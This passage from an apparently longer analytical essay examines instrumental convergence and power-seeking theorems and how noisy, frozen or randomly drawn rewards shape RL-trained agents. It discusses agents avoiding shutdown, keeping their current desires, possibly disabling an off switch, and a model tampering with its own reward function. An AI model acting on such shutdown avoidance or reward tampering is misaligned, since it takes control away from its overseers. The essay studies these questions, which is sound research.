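which holds for any p below about 46%. The limit depends only on the relative sizes of the gaps. With values of 0.508, 0.506, 0.505 and 0.502 it is also 46%, although the agent has a hundredth as much to gain. If all four values are 0.5, the agent has no reason to take the risk and none to avoid it.

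When Proposition 1 applies but Proposition 2 does not, only some agents will accept a risk. In the version where S remains available after "on", an agent that likes S best gains nothing from the extra options, so it would not take a risk to get them.

Tarsney applies these results to survival. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so only one lottery remains. If a surviving agent could bring about that same lottery by doing nothing, survival offers everything that destruction does and usually more. Similar reasoning applies to free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

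Real choices usually involve trade-offs, as Tarsney acknowledges. In the original four-outcome example, "on" permanently gives up S, so neither proposition applies. "On" is still more likely, but the three conditions do not determine how much more likely. With independent continuous draws, "off" has a probability of 25%. If the draw instead nearly always gives three outcomes a value of 1 and the fourth a value of 0, S is one of the best outcomes in three out of four such draws. An agent that tosses a coin between equally good actions then chooses "off" almost 37.5% of the time.

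Sometimes even which action is better depends on the draw. Suppose one action lets the agent rule out one of the four outcomes, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. If three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, the first action is better, with an expected value of 1 against 5/6. If one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0, the second is better, with 1/2 against 1/3. Both kinds of draw can be symmetric across the outcomes. Tarsney uses pairs of choices like this to prove that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what random agents will choose in every case.

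The predictions are firmer when an agent has a chance of nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because almost any other situation offers less, whatever the agent wants. Where gaining power requires sacrifices and power is always limited, as is true for most people, Tarsney thinks the results may reveal little about behaviour.

### Draws over whole histories

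All these results concern reward functions that assign random numbers to states or outcomes. If the reward function instead assigns a random number to each complete history, including every action the agent took, the bias can disappear.

Suppose the agent chooses "off" or "on" and then presses one of three buttons. After "on", the buttons lead to A, B and C. After "off", they do nothing, but a log still records which one the agent pressed. Three histories now begin with "off" and three with "on". If each gets an independent number, the best of the six is equally likely to begin with either, so "off" is optimal with probability 1/2.

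The same holds for longer sequences. If the agent has k possible actions at every step and the log records every action it takes, the same number of histories start with each first action. Each first action is therefore optimal with probability 1/k, and these agents don't favour any kind of action overall. Any sequence of actions, however pointless it looks, is optimal under some of these reward functions.

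If the histories contain only what the agent observes, the bias can instead become much stronger. Suppose that after "on" the agent chooses one of three images to look at, ten times in a row, while after "off" it sees only a blank screen. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories after "on" and one after "off", so "off" is optimal with probability 1/59,050.

The appropriate draw depends on what an agent could care about. The first assumes that the agent can still act after shutdown and that its reward depends on those actions, which is odd for a machine that is switched off. If shutdown ends all action, only one history begins with "off", and its probability returns to 1/4. But an agent might well care about how it reaches an outcome, and a draw over states excludes this.

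### Gallow's narrower biases

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, allows for such preferences. The paper tests the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different goals will pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires give a number to each possible world. The numbers are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. Each world includes a record of what the agent did, so two different acts never lead to the same world.

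For a single choice between two acts, Gallow proves that a random agent is equally likely to prefer either, however complicated their consequences. The probability of 3/4 for "on" is consistent with this result because it applies when the agent can choose among A, B and C later, and so compares S with the best of them. If "on" instead led to A, B or C by chance, with a probability of 1/3 each, the agent would compare S with the average of the three, and "off" would be better half the time.

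With three or more acts and normally distributed desires, the agent is biased even in a single choice towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a known world, while two others each lead to one of four worlds with equal probability. Averaging over four worlds halves the standard deviation of an act's expected value, so the predictable act is more likely to have an extreme value in either direction. It has about a 40% chance of being the best of the three, compared with 30% for each of the others, and it is also the most likely to be the worst.

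Gallow finds two further biases when an agent makes a sequence of choices. It is biased towards acts that allow more choices later, which explains the 3/4, and towards keeping its present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between a and b, but could first change its desires so that it would certainly choose a. If it changes them, it gets a with new desires; otherwise it gets the better of a and b with its old desires. If the values of these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, keeping the old desires is best with probability 2/3.

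None of these biases is a general preference for survival. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, a random agent is more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices. Gallow finds no general bias towards resources or self-improvement either, and concludes that the biases support predictions of catastrophe only weakly at best.

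Gallow also objects that some definitions of power already imply that it is useful. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful to everyone, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that the two propositions are elementary but have the nontrivial consequence that agents may give things up or take risks to get power.

This reply assumes that different acts can lead to the same outcome. If every outcome includes a record of the act, "on" can never offer all the lotteries that "off" does, and neither proposition applies. Tarsney accepts that no means would then be certain to attract every agent, since an agent might strongly dislike the act itself. A weaker tendency might survive, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it. Tarsney leaves a full treatment of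 this to later work.

### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the conclusion drawn from the theorems of Turner and colleagues. To support fears of catastrophe, an argument must show that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much stronger claim than that they would avoid shutdown. An agent could also have power in Turner and colleagues' sense and use it to help people.

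Thorstad also argues that the count is too easy to reverse. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that entering it is more likely to be optimal than staying out. In the four-outcome example, replacing S with ten harmless states, each with its own independently drawn number, would make "off" optimal with probability 10/13, or about 77%.

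This creates a dilemma. Anyone who accepts the result has found an easy way to make most agents safe. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the harmless states as much the same, but that reply abandons counting states, which the original argument against shutdown also depended on.

The second reply seems right, and it weakens the original argument. If the ten harmless states always share one number, the probability of "off" falls back to 1/4. The answer therefore depends on which differences between states an agent could care about, and the theorems take this as given.

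The objection applies less to Tarsney's first proposition. Dreamland attracts agents partly because those that stay outside can never enter it later. If an agent that chooses "on" can still move to any of the ten harmless states afterwards, "on" offers 13 outcomes and "off" offers only ten of those. "On" is then strictly better with probability 3/13 and equally good otherwise, so an agent that tosses a coin when indifferent chooses it with probability 8/13, or about 62%. Adding more harmless states brings this probability closer to 50% but never below it.

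### From rearranged values to behaviour

Thorstad's other main objection is to the step from an orbit to an agent, because an agent acts on its own values, and most rearrangements of them may be values it could never have had. In Thorstad's example, a person can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but this does not show that the person nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that rank a crime highest, without making a crime any more likely.

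The arithmetic supports Thorstad. In the orbit of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, 18 of the 24 functions favour "on". But if a designer deliberately gives 0.8 to S and the agent ends up with that function, it will choose "off" with certainty. The other 23 functions would matter only if the process that produced the agent could have assigned the numbers differently, and then the probability of each arrangement would matter too.

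Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that their use of "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking, but counting rearrangements cannot settle whether it is.

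Tarsney's random draw represents an observer's ignorance, and the paper does not argue that real AI systems have random or nearly random goals. It adds that the exact probability may matter little for safety, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming. Thorstad would question whether anyone is that ignorant. Developers choose the training data and the environment, and Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to learn enough about morality to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. That expectation is also a claim about what training produces, and it needs its own evidence.

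## When the draw is made: how noise becomes a reward function

The same random numbers can act as pure noise or as a reward function, depending on when they are drawn and what the agent knows when it chooses. Suppose the rewards for S, A, B and C are again drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

| Timing of the draw | What the agent learns | Average reward per step after "off" | Average reward per step after "on" | First choice |
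|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afresh at every payment | Nothing in advance | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| Once | Nothing before it settles in an outcome | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| Once | The numbers for A, B and C, after choosing "on" | 0.5 | 0.75 | Always "on" |
| Once | All four numbers, before its first move | The number for S | The highest of the other three | "Off" in 1/4 of draws, "on" in 3/4 |

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used random rewards from this same range to train language models.

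When the reward is drawn anew at every payment, high and low draws largely cancel. At γ = 0.9, the return averages 5 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. With a single draw that the agent never learns, the average is the same but the standard deviation is about 2.9, because a low draw is repeated in every payment. All four outcomes carry the same risk, so even an agent that dislikes risk is indifferent between them.

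When the agent learns the numbers only after "on", it always chooses "on". In a quarter of draws S has the highest number and "off" would have been better, but the agent cannot know this before it chooses. The 3/4 probability of "on" applies when the agent knows its goals and the observer does not. If the agent does not know them either but expects to find out, the observer can predict "on" with certainty.

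### The best on average and the average of the best

Let V(π) be the return of policy π under the numbers drawn. An agent that must choose a policy before learning anything can expect at most max E[V(π)], where the maximum is over policies. An agent that sees the numbers first can expect E[max V(π)]. The second is never smaller:

max E[V(π)] ≤ E[max V(π)].

To prove this, take any policy π. In each draw, its return is at most that of the best policy for that draw. Averaging over draws gives E[V(π)] ≤ E[max V(π)]. This holds for every policy, including the one with the highest average, so the inequality follows. The two sides are equal only if a single policy is best in almost every draw.

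In the four-outcome example at γ = 0.9, the left side is 5 and the right side is 8, so seeing the rewards before choosing is worth 3. Under a constant reward, seeing them first adds nothing. POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, is an average of maxima, so it assumes the agent knows its reward function.

An agent would benefit even from fresh noise if it knew every future reward in advance. It would choose the outcome with the highest return, and that return would average about 5.7.

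The same inequality explains why Q-learning overestimates the value of the action that looks best when its estimates are noisy. When rewards are drawn once, the agent keeps receiving the one it picked, so its gain is real, unlike the apparent gain in Q-learning, which comes from lucky errors that do not recur.

### Free information and option value

The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 stating that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility. Tarsney explains that if an agent hears some news before choosing, and its available actions stay the same, it can still decide to take the same action whatever it hears. This gives it exactly the prospects it would have had without the news, so it loses nothing by listening.

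For a piece of news I, the theorem puts the value of listening between the two sides of the earlier inequality:

max E[V(π)] ≤ E[max E[V(π) | I]] ≤ E[max V(π)].

Suppose the agent learns only whether the number for S is above 0.5. If it is, S averages 0.75 and the agent chooses "off". If not, S averages 0.25 and the agent chooses "on", which averages 0.5. Overall, the agent averages 0.625 per step, compared with 0.5 without this information and 0.8 with full knowledge.

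When the agent sees the numbers for A, B and C after choosing "on", that choice is worth 0.25 per step more than "off". Economists call this advantage option value, the benefit of postponing a decision until more information arrives. It requires both information and a remaining choice. "On" is worth only 0.5 if the agent has to commit to A, B or C before seeing the numbers, or if it sees them but chance then picks the outcome.

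Option value also depends on how much the numbers vary. If they range only from 0.4 to 0.6, "on" is worth 0.55. If they are all certain to be 0.5, "on" is worth 0.5, the same as "off". An agent with a constant reward therefore gains nothing by keeping its options open, however much it expects to learn.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent gives up nothing to get the information, which Tarsney notes is almost never literally true. In the example, the premium of 0.25 per step adds 2.5 to the return at γ = 0.9, so the agent would give up any amount of return below 2.5 to choose "on". Tarsney's version also assumes that agents expect to keep their goals and continue choosing well. An agent that expected to pick the worst of A, B and C would value "on" at only 0.25 per step and prefer "off".

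An agent can also learn by trying the outcomes. Suppose that after "on" it can move freely between A, B and C, and learns each number by receiving it as a reward. If it tries each outcome for one step and then stays with the best, its return averages 6.8, compared with 7.5 if it sees the numbers immediately and 5 after "off". If every reward is a new draw, the same strategy averages 5, because past rewards don't help predict future ones.

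### Noise frozen in a dataset

A learner can turn pure noise into a reward function by storing it. Suppose it collects 100 rewards from each of the four outcomes, with a new draw every time, and then always chooses the outcome with the highest average. The true averages are all 0.5, so no choice is better than any other. But the stored averages differ slightly by chance, and the learner optimises them as it would any other reward function. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest stored average, so the learner has only a one in four chance of choosing S.

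More data makes the differences between the four averages smaller but doesn't remove them. The highest average is typically about 0.53 after 100 payments from each outcome and 0.503 after 10,000. A plain maximiser still picks the outcome with the highest average, and chance still determines which outcome that is. With a fixed penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the differences affect the policy less as they shrink.

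Unequal amounts of data change the odds. If the learner has one reward from S and 100 from each of the others, it picks S about 48% of the time, because a single reward is much more likely to be extreme than an average of 100.

Reusing the data also affects how far the model moves. Suppose a language model trains on 500 questions, each with four stored answers whose rewards were set once by coin flips. The updates in the first pass point in unrelated directions, but if the steps are small, each update in the second pass roughly repeats the direction of the earlier update on the same question. A hundred passes therefore move the model about 100 times as far as one pass, compared with about ten times as far if the coins were flipped again for each pass.

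Mao and colleagues came close to this design when they trained two OLMo checkpoints on each other's answers. For each set of four runs, they drew a table of 500 × 4 coin flips in advance and used it in all four. However, each run used each flip only once, so no model could learn the table by repetition. The table alone did not determine the results, since the later checkpoint reached 80% when the flips applied to the earlier checkpoint's answers but only 18% when the same flips applied to its own.

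Forecasting datasets contain frozen noise too. The right forecast for a fair coin is 50%, but a dataset records only heads or tails. Under squared error, a 50% forecast always receives a penalty of 0.25. A 100% forecast of heads receives an average penalty of 0.5 over new tosses, but no penalty on a stored toss that came up heads. A model that sees the same question repeatedly can therefore improve its score by memorising the result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that its experiment with randomised outcomes is sensitive to the particular flips in the data. In most cases the noisy feedback was harmful, and it rarely led to better performance than rewarding correct formatting alone.

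Wrong answer keys also stay fixed during training, but models don't always learn them. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes a test in which researchers randomly altered answers in a mathematics dataset, for example by adding or subtracting a number up to 10. Training still worked well with 60% of the answers wrong. With 90% wrong, it worked less well than training on a single problem with a correct answer. A random wrong key rewards one particular wrong answer, and the model can learn that answer only if it produces it.

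Llama does seem to have learned wrong keys in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. Its training reward on mathematics rose at a similar pace whether none or 90% of the keys were wrong, but its test performance was worse at the higher error rates. The researchers take this as a sign that Llama was fitting the errors.

### Shuffled preferences

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network that scores answers. They fit it to pairs of answers in which somebody has marked one as better. The usual loss for a pair is −log σ(r(w) − r(l)), where r(w) is the score of the preferred answer, r(l) is the score of the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as r(w) − r(l) grows.

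Suppose a coin flip decides which of two answers is labelled as preferred. If the coin were flipped again every time the network saw the pair, the network would do best to score both answers equally, for an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69. In a real dataset, each pair usually has one fixed label, so a flexible enough network can memorise the labels and bring the training loss close to zero. It then ranks the answers in a fixed order, even though the labels contained no information about quality.

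Such a network would probably predict human preferences for new answers no better than chance, but its reward would not be constant, so a language model trained against it could still exploit differences in score.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that standard training forces a reward model to memorise wrong labels, because the expected loss includes a term for fitting them. This claim seems too strong, because with coin-flip labels the expected loss is lowest when all answers get the same score, which requires no memorisation. The network memorises noise only when the dataset is limited and the network is flexible enough to fit the noise in it.

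In the resulting reward function, the scores of similar answers would probably be correlated rather than independently random. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that reward models memorise incidental features of a dataset, such as which language model wrote an answer, and rely too much on simple cues such as length. With shuffled labels, some of these features would correlate with the labels by chance. Among 1,000 pairs, for example, the longer answer might win 51.6% of the coin flips, a typical deviation from 50%. A network that learned this pattern would tend to favour long answers in general.

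When only some of the labels are wrong, the data still contains a real ranking, but the reward model can learn the errors along with it. Scoring an answer repeatedly does not average these errors out, because the same answer gets the same score every time. Training a language model for longer on this reward may lead it to answers that the errors favour. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that adding 15% label noise to the reward model's data lowered the results of every method tested, as judged by a separate "gold" reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining several reward models reduced this kind of damage at noise levels of 25% and 35%. Combining models partly cancels the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share.

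The most direct comparison between frozen noise and a constant comes from supervised training. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) describes language models trained on human answers, with more weight on the answers people preferred. As a control, the researchers shuffled the weights among answers to the same prompt, ten times for each of four combinations of model and dataset. In all 40 cases, the resulting models predicted human answers worse than models trained with equal weights. The real weights increased the models' preference for the favoured answers more than any shuffle did, and no shuffle harmed prediction less than the real weights did.

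Unlucky shuffles are unlikely to explain forty results in the same direction. More likely, uneven weights make a model learn mostly from part of its data, whichever part that is. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) includes a similar control that trains on permuted labels with the same method, so that the model undergoes as much optimisation as in the main experiment.

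### Untrained reward networks and hashes

A reward model can rank answers before it is trained on any preferences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) starts its reward model as a random linear function of a language model's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and then trains it on human labels. Without that training, the model would be a fixed reward function with randomly chosen weights.

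They also rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Rescaling an untrained network's scores this way would make their random differences as large as the meaningful differences in a trained network's scores. A penalty for straying from the reference policy would then suppress the random differences little more than it would suppress the meaningful ones.

A developer can also freeze noise with a hash function, which turns a text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The developer could hash each question together with its answer, and give a reward of 1 if the result is even and 0 if it is odd. If each question had four possible answers, about 15 out of 16 questions would have at least one rewarded answer, which a learner could find by trying all four.

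Changing a single comma in a long answer would produce a new hash and possibly a different reward. A language model that never wrote the same answer twice would in effect get a new coin flip each time, even though the reward function was fixed. If its answers became less varied, it would start to repeat some and could learn which ones earned a reward. If the developer hashed only the final answer to a mathematics problem, the model would start repeating answers much sooner, because many lines of reasoning end in the same number.

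No published experiment appears to have trained a language model to maximise an untrained reward network, a hash of its answers, or a reward model fitted entirely to shuffled preferences, so we don't know how the results would compare with those from fresh coin flips. A simple test would train some copies of a model on one of these fixed reward functions and others on coin flips, with the same probability of a reward, and vary how often the model sees each question.

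### Freezing noise on purpose

Some learning methods keep random numbers fixed for a while to help an agent explore. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains the benefit with a boat on a grid of N rows and N columns. The boat starts in the top left corner and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to contain treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. To open it, the agent has to go right at all N steps, and each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N. In each square, the agent must also learn which of two buttons moves the boat right.

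An agent that acts only on averages never opens the chest, because the contents are worth 0 on average and reaching it carries a penalty of 0.01. An agent that presses buttons at random opens it with probability (1/2)ᴺ per attempt. For N = 50, that takes about 1.1 quadrillion attempts on average.

Osband and colleagues instead let the agent draw a random value function from those that are plausible given what it has seen so far. A value function gives an expected return for each action in each state. The agent acts as if the drawn function were correct for a whole episode, here one journey down the grid, and then draws another. Before the agent has opened the chest, the chest holds treasure in about half of the draws. In those episodes the agent goes right wherever it knows the button, and learns at least one new button on the way. It can expect to find the best policy within 2N episodes,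 or 100 for N = 50.

This works only if the agent keeps its draw for the whole journey. Suppose it already knows what every button does but makes a new draw at each step. Half of the draws favour going right and half favour going left, so it reaches the chest with probability (1/2)ᴺ, no better than pressing buttons at random. If it keeps one draw throughout, the probability is 1/2. Osband and colleagues make the same criticism of a 1998 algorithm that drew new values at every step.

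In practice, their agents produce a random value function by adding random noise to their stored data and fitting a function to the result. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) developed the approach for value functions that are weighted sums of known features. The 2017 work also applied it to neural networks, in a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart.

In the boat example, an agent can do without randomness by assuming there is treasure until it learns otherwise, and it then needs at most N episodes. Osband and colleagues prefer random draws because they are easier to compute in complex problems. The draws also vary less as the agent learns. Once the agent has opened the chest, every plausible value function gives the chest the same value, so the agent either goes there every time or stays away. An agent that explores through occasional random actions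 would keep making moves it already knew to be bad.

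## Which conclusions carry over from one condition to another

The table applies four common conclusions to the four-outcome example. Coin-flip rewards have their own column because, unlike noisy rewards, they have no underlying ranking of the outcomes.

| Conclusion | Constant reward | Coin-flip reward | Noisy reward | Randomly drawn reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All policies tie | Yes | Yes, on average | No | No, if the draw is continuous |
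| Agents avoid shutdown more often than not | Depends on the tie-breaking rule | Depends on the tie-breaking rule | Depends on the true ranking; no if S is best | Yes, in 3/4 of draws |
| Agents accept costs to avoid shutdown | No reason to | No reason to | Only if the true ranking favours staying on | Yes, up to a limit, in the same 3/4 of draws |
| The starting model decides how training ends | Yes, with the learning rule and luck | Largely, with the algorithm and luck | Less and less as data accumulates | Only if training fails to find the best option |

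Each of the five arguments below takes an entry from one column and uses it in another.

### An agent to which nothing matters

Most reward functions make "on" optimal, but this need not hold for a constant reward. It therefore doesn't follow that an agent to which nothing matters will probably stay on. The constant function is the only member of its orbit, and a draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of producing it. Tarsney mentions that such functions could be made impossible, but gives them probability zero because the proofs need no more than that.

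Predicting what an indifferent agent does requires a rule for how it picks. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the earlier theorems from optimal agents to many other ways of choosing. In its framework, a decision rule takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives each outcome a probability. In the four-outcome example, the rule is retargetable away from shutdown if there is a single swap of outcomes that, applied to any parameter for which S is more likely than A, B and C combined, makes S less likely than those three combined. Then, in every orbit, at least as many parameters favour the other three outcomes as favour S. If three swaps work and always produce different parameters, the majority is at least three to one.

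The result does not require the agent to maximise reward. An agent that minimises reward chooses "off" only when S has the lowest number, which happens in 6 of the 24 arrangements of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The result also covers agents that accept any outcome above a threshold, and agents that favour better outcomes without always choosing the best.

The result even covers an agent that ignores its reward function and picks each final outcome with equal probability. Several of Turner and Tadepalli's other rules do the same under a constant reward, because they treat equally good outcomes alike. This is the best available support for the claim that an indifferent agent will stay on, but it depends on what the agent picks between.

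| Picking rule | Probability of shutdown |
|---|---|
| Each final outcome equally likely | 1/4 |
| Each action equally likely at every choice | 1/2 |
| Always "on" first | 0 |
| Always "off" first | 1 |

Turner and Tadepalli distinguish the first two rules by noting that "randomly turning a steering wheel is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination". Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of traps, in which the player starts with five possible actions. If the player dies unless it climbs down a ladder, picking the first action at random leads to death with probability 4/5, yet climbing down is optimal for most reward functions over outcomes.

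They also describe a "stubborn" rule that always picks the smaller set of outcomes. No change of parameter affects it, so their theorem does not apply. When they discuss learning algorithms that explore several rooms of the game, they set constant reward vectors aside because they predict that, in that case, "inductive bias would produce agents which do not leave the first room", although leaving would open up more outcomes. Inductive bias here means the tendencies built into the learning method.

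Many programs run by default until something stops them, and an indifferent agent built that way would keep running without valuing its own survival.

However it picks, such an agent has no reason to pay for staying on. Compare it with an agent whose randomly drawn rewards are 0.31 for S, 0.74 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.58 for C. Suppose that "on" now carries a risk q of landing in B for good. The agent accepts the risk if

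0.74(1 − q) + 0.12q > 0.31,

which holds for any q below about 69%. An agent that picks evenly among the four outcomes chooses "on" 75% of the time whether the risk is 0, 69% or 99%. If disabling the off switch were one of its options, it might do that too, by chance. But it would not do so more often when it stood to lose more, or less often when the attempt became more dangerous. An observer who saw only that three quarters of agents stay on could not tell the two kinds apart. Varying the risk would help distinguish them.

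### A noisy reward and a constant one

Another argument is that a system trained on noisy rewards may end up doing anything, because every policy is optimal under a constant reward and a single noisy reward contains almost no information.

Judging a noisy reward by a single sample is a mistake because the errors average out over many samples. Suppose outcomes S, A, B and C have true rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and a learner picks the outcome with the highest average. After 10 samples from each outcome, it picks S about 55% of the time, A 25%, B 16% and C 3%. After 400 samples from each, it picks S about 99.8% of the time. If the rewards were pure noise, each outcome would have a 25% chance of being picked regardless of the number of samples.

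The argument does work if there is no true ranking behind the errors, or if a checker is no more accurate than a coin flip. It partly works if the true ranking contains a tie. If S and A were both worth 0.8, the learner could settle on either, but with enough data it would still avoid B and C. Systematic errors, such as those of a faulty sensor, can lead the learner to the wrong outcome, but that failure is predictable.

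Random errors in the reward leave the optimal policies unchanged, but this doesn't show that coin-flip training is harmless. Every policy is optimal when the reward is a coin flip, so the result puts no limit on what training does. Coin-flip rewards did change some language models a great deal.

### Coin-flip training as evidence about random goals

Someone might also take the coin-flip experiments as evidence of how systems with random goals behave. They would reason that a coin flip is a random reward and that a system adopts its training reward as a goal, so the trained models have random goals.

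The word "random" means different things for noisy rewards and randomly drawn reward functions. A randomly drawn reward function ranks outcomes, but even a system that perfectly adopted coin-flip rewards as its goal would have no ranking of answers. The gains in these experiments came from abilities the models already had, and the models had no choice about shutting down in the tests.

A better experiment would draw a reward function once for each system, hold it fixed, and train until the system had learned it. The experiment would need many systems because the prediction is about proportions. With 40 separate draws in the four-outcome example, about 30 systems should choose "on" if they learn their rewards perfectly. If training instead made both first actions equally likely, the expected number would be 20, and 30 or more systems would choose "on" in only about one in a thousand such experiments.

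The training method would also have to respond to the reward. This is easy in simple cases. If rewards contain no errors, a learner that tries the four outcomes at random 20 times has a 98.7% chance of trying them all, and can then pick the best. It is much harder in Montezuma's Revenge. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, does not explore well enough to leave the first room. If it never finds the items outside that room, changing their rewards does not affect what it learns. They expect the tendency to be stronger in algorithms such as Go-Explore, which was designed to explore when rewards are rare.

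A weak learner could therefore fail to show a preference for "on" even if its reward function favoured it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally easier to retarget, and so will produce systems that seek power under most reward functions. Their examples make the link between exploration and retargeting plausible, but do not show which reward functions developers will use.

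### Noise in training as a source of random goals

A related argument is that noise in training gives a system random goals, because training forms the system's goals and the errors in training are random. Turner and Tadepalli come close to the premise that training forms goals. In a passage they describe as speculation, they suggest that "different reward parameter settings would train different internal goals into the agent". They compare this to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change the person's priorities.

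Their suggestion concerns different reward functions that each stay fixed during training. When errors are independent and average zero, every training run has the same underlying reward function. The errors push the learner in different directions at different times, and none lasts long enough to define a goal. Errors can define a goal only if the learner keeps reusing the same ones, as with frozen noise.

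Alexander Turner argues that reinforcement learning agents do not, in general, optimise reward, which raises a further difficulty. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the robot was not thinking about the button, the reward cannot strengthen thoughts about the button, so the robot may learn to tidy up without ever wanting the button pressed. On this view, rewarding a model when a coin comes up heads likewise strengthens whatever the model was doing at the time, which depends on its existing habits.

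Critics reply that this describes only some kinds of training. An agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward does pursue reward, because its designers built it to. Turner's revised argument does not cover such agents.

Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so a model may already be reasoning about how to get a high reward. Training can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner now accepts this point and thinks models are more likely to pursue reward for its own sake than he thought in 2022.

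Turner disputes the further argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for the spread of genes without producing animals that aim at spreading their genes. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes with it, such as putting rubbish in the bin. This answers the claim that reward-seeking is inevitable, but it doesn't show how common reward-seeking is. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. One such experiment cannot settle how common reward-seeking is in other models or after longer training, and a model could pursue reward without tampering with its reward function.

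Even if the critics are right, a reward-seeking model whose rewards were set by coin flips would have reward as its goal, not a random goal. It would get 0.5 on average for any ordinary answer, so it would be indifferent between answers. But if it could rig the coin to come up 1 every time, it would get twice as much. A constant reward of 1 would give it no incentive to rig the reward, provided 1 is the highest reward available.

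Chance in training may still influence which goal a system acquires. When two goals earn the same reward, as with the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place, small accidents of training could determine which one the system learns. But these accidents don't make all possible goals equally likely. Under Cross's learning rule with equal rewards, for example, a learner is most likely to settle on the outcome it favoured at the start. Tarsney's results require a symmetric draw, so they don't apply to goals that arise this way.

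Turner and Tadepalli's framework may offer a repair, because its parameter need not be a reward function. In one of their examples, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. The parameter could also be the random seed that determines a training run's coin flips. Suppose that whenever a seed produces a system that favours shutdown, swapping two parts of that seed produces a system that favours staying on. Then at least as many seeds would produce systems that favour staying on as systems that favour shutdown. The coin-flip experiments give no evidence of this symmetry, and it seems unlikely in a model that starts with strong habits.

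### An agent that thinks probably nothing matters

An agent could also be unsure whether anything matters. Suppose it gives probability p to a ranking R and probability 1 − p to the view that every outcome is worth the same amount c. If p is only 1%, one might expect it to behave as if indifferent.

For any two options x and y, the difference in expected value is

[pR(x) + (1 − p)c] − [pR(y) + (1 − p)c] = p[R(x) − R(y)].

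The constant cancels, and the remaining difference has the same sign as R(x) − R(y) for any p above zero. With p = 0.01, c = 0.5 and the ranking used above, the expected value is 0.503 for S and 0.501 for A, so the agent still chooses S. This case has the same form as the nearly constant reward, with p in place of ε.

The agent's attitude to risk is also the same, because p shrinks possible gains and losses equally. The option value of "on" shrinks too, from 0.25 to 0.25p per step. At p = 0.01 this is only 0.0025, but nothing offsets it.

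Ross makes this kind of argument about ethics in *Rejecting ethical deflationism* (2006). Suppose someone thinks that sending a runaway trolley left is either better than sending it right or equally good. The first possibility gives them a reason to send it left, and the second gives no reason to send it right. Ross concludes that, when deciding what to do, people should reject theories on which all options are equally good, however probable those theories are.

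Ross compares a theory's probability with its disparity, the gap between the value of the best option and the average value of the others. A constant theory has a disparity of zero, so it carries no weight at any probability, but a theory with a small disparity can determine the choice if it is probable enough. Suppose S is better than C by 0.6 on one theory, and C is better than S by 0.006 on another. An agent that maximises expected value prefers S until its credence in the second theory exceeds about 99%.

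The cancellation also requires that nothing else affect the choice. Suppose that choosing S rather than A carries a penalty of 0.01 per step, even if the outcomes themselves are equally good. The agent then chooses S over A only if 0.2p exceeds 0.01, so p must be above 5%. A penalty like this, or a sizeable one for deviating from a reference policy, can make an agent with a small p act almost as if it were indifferent.

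### When nothing has a value at all

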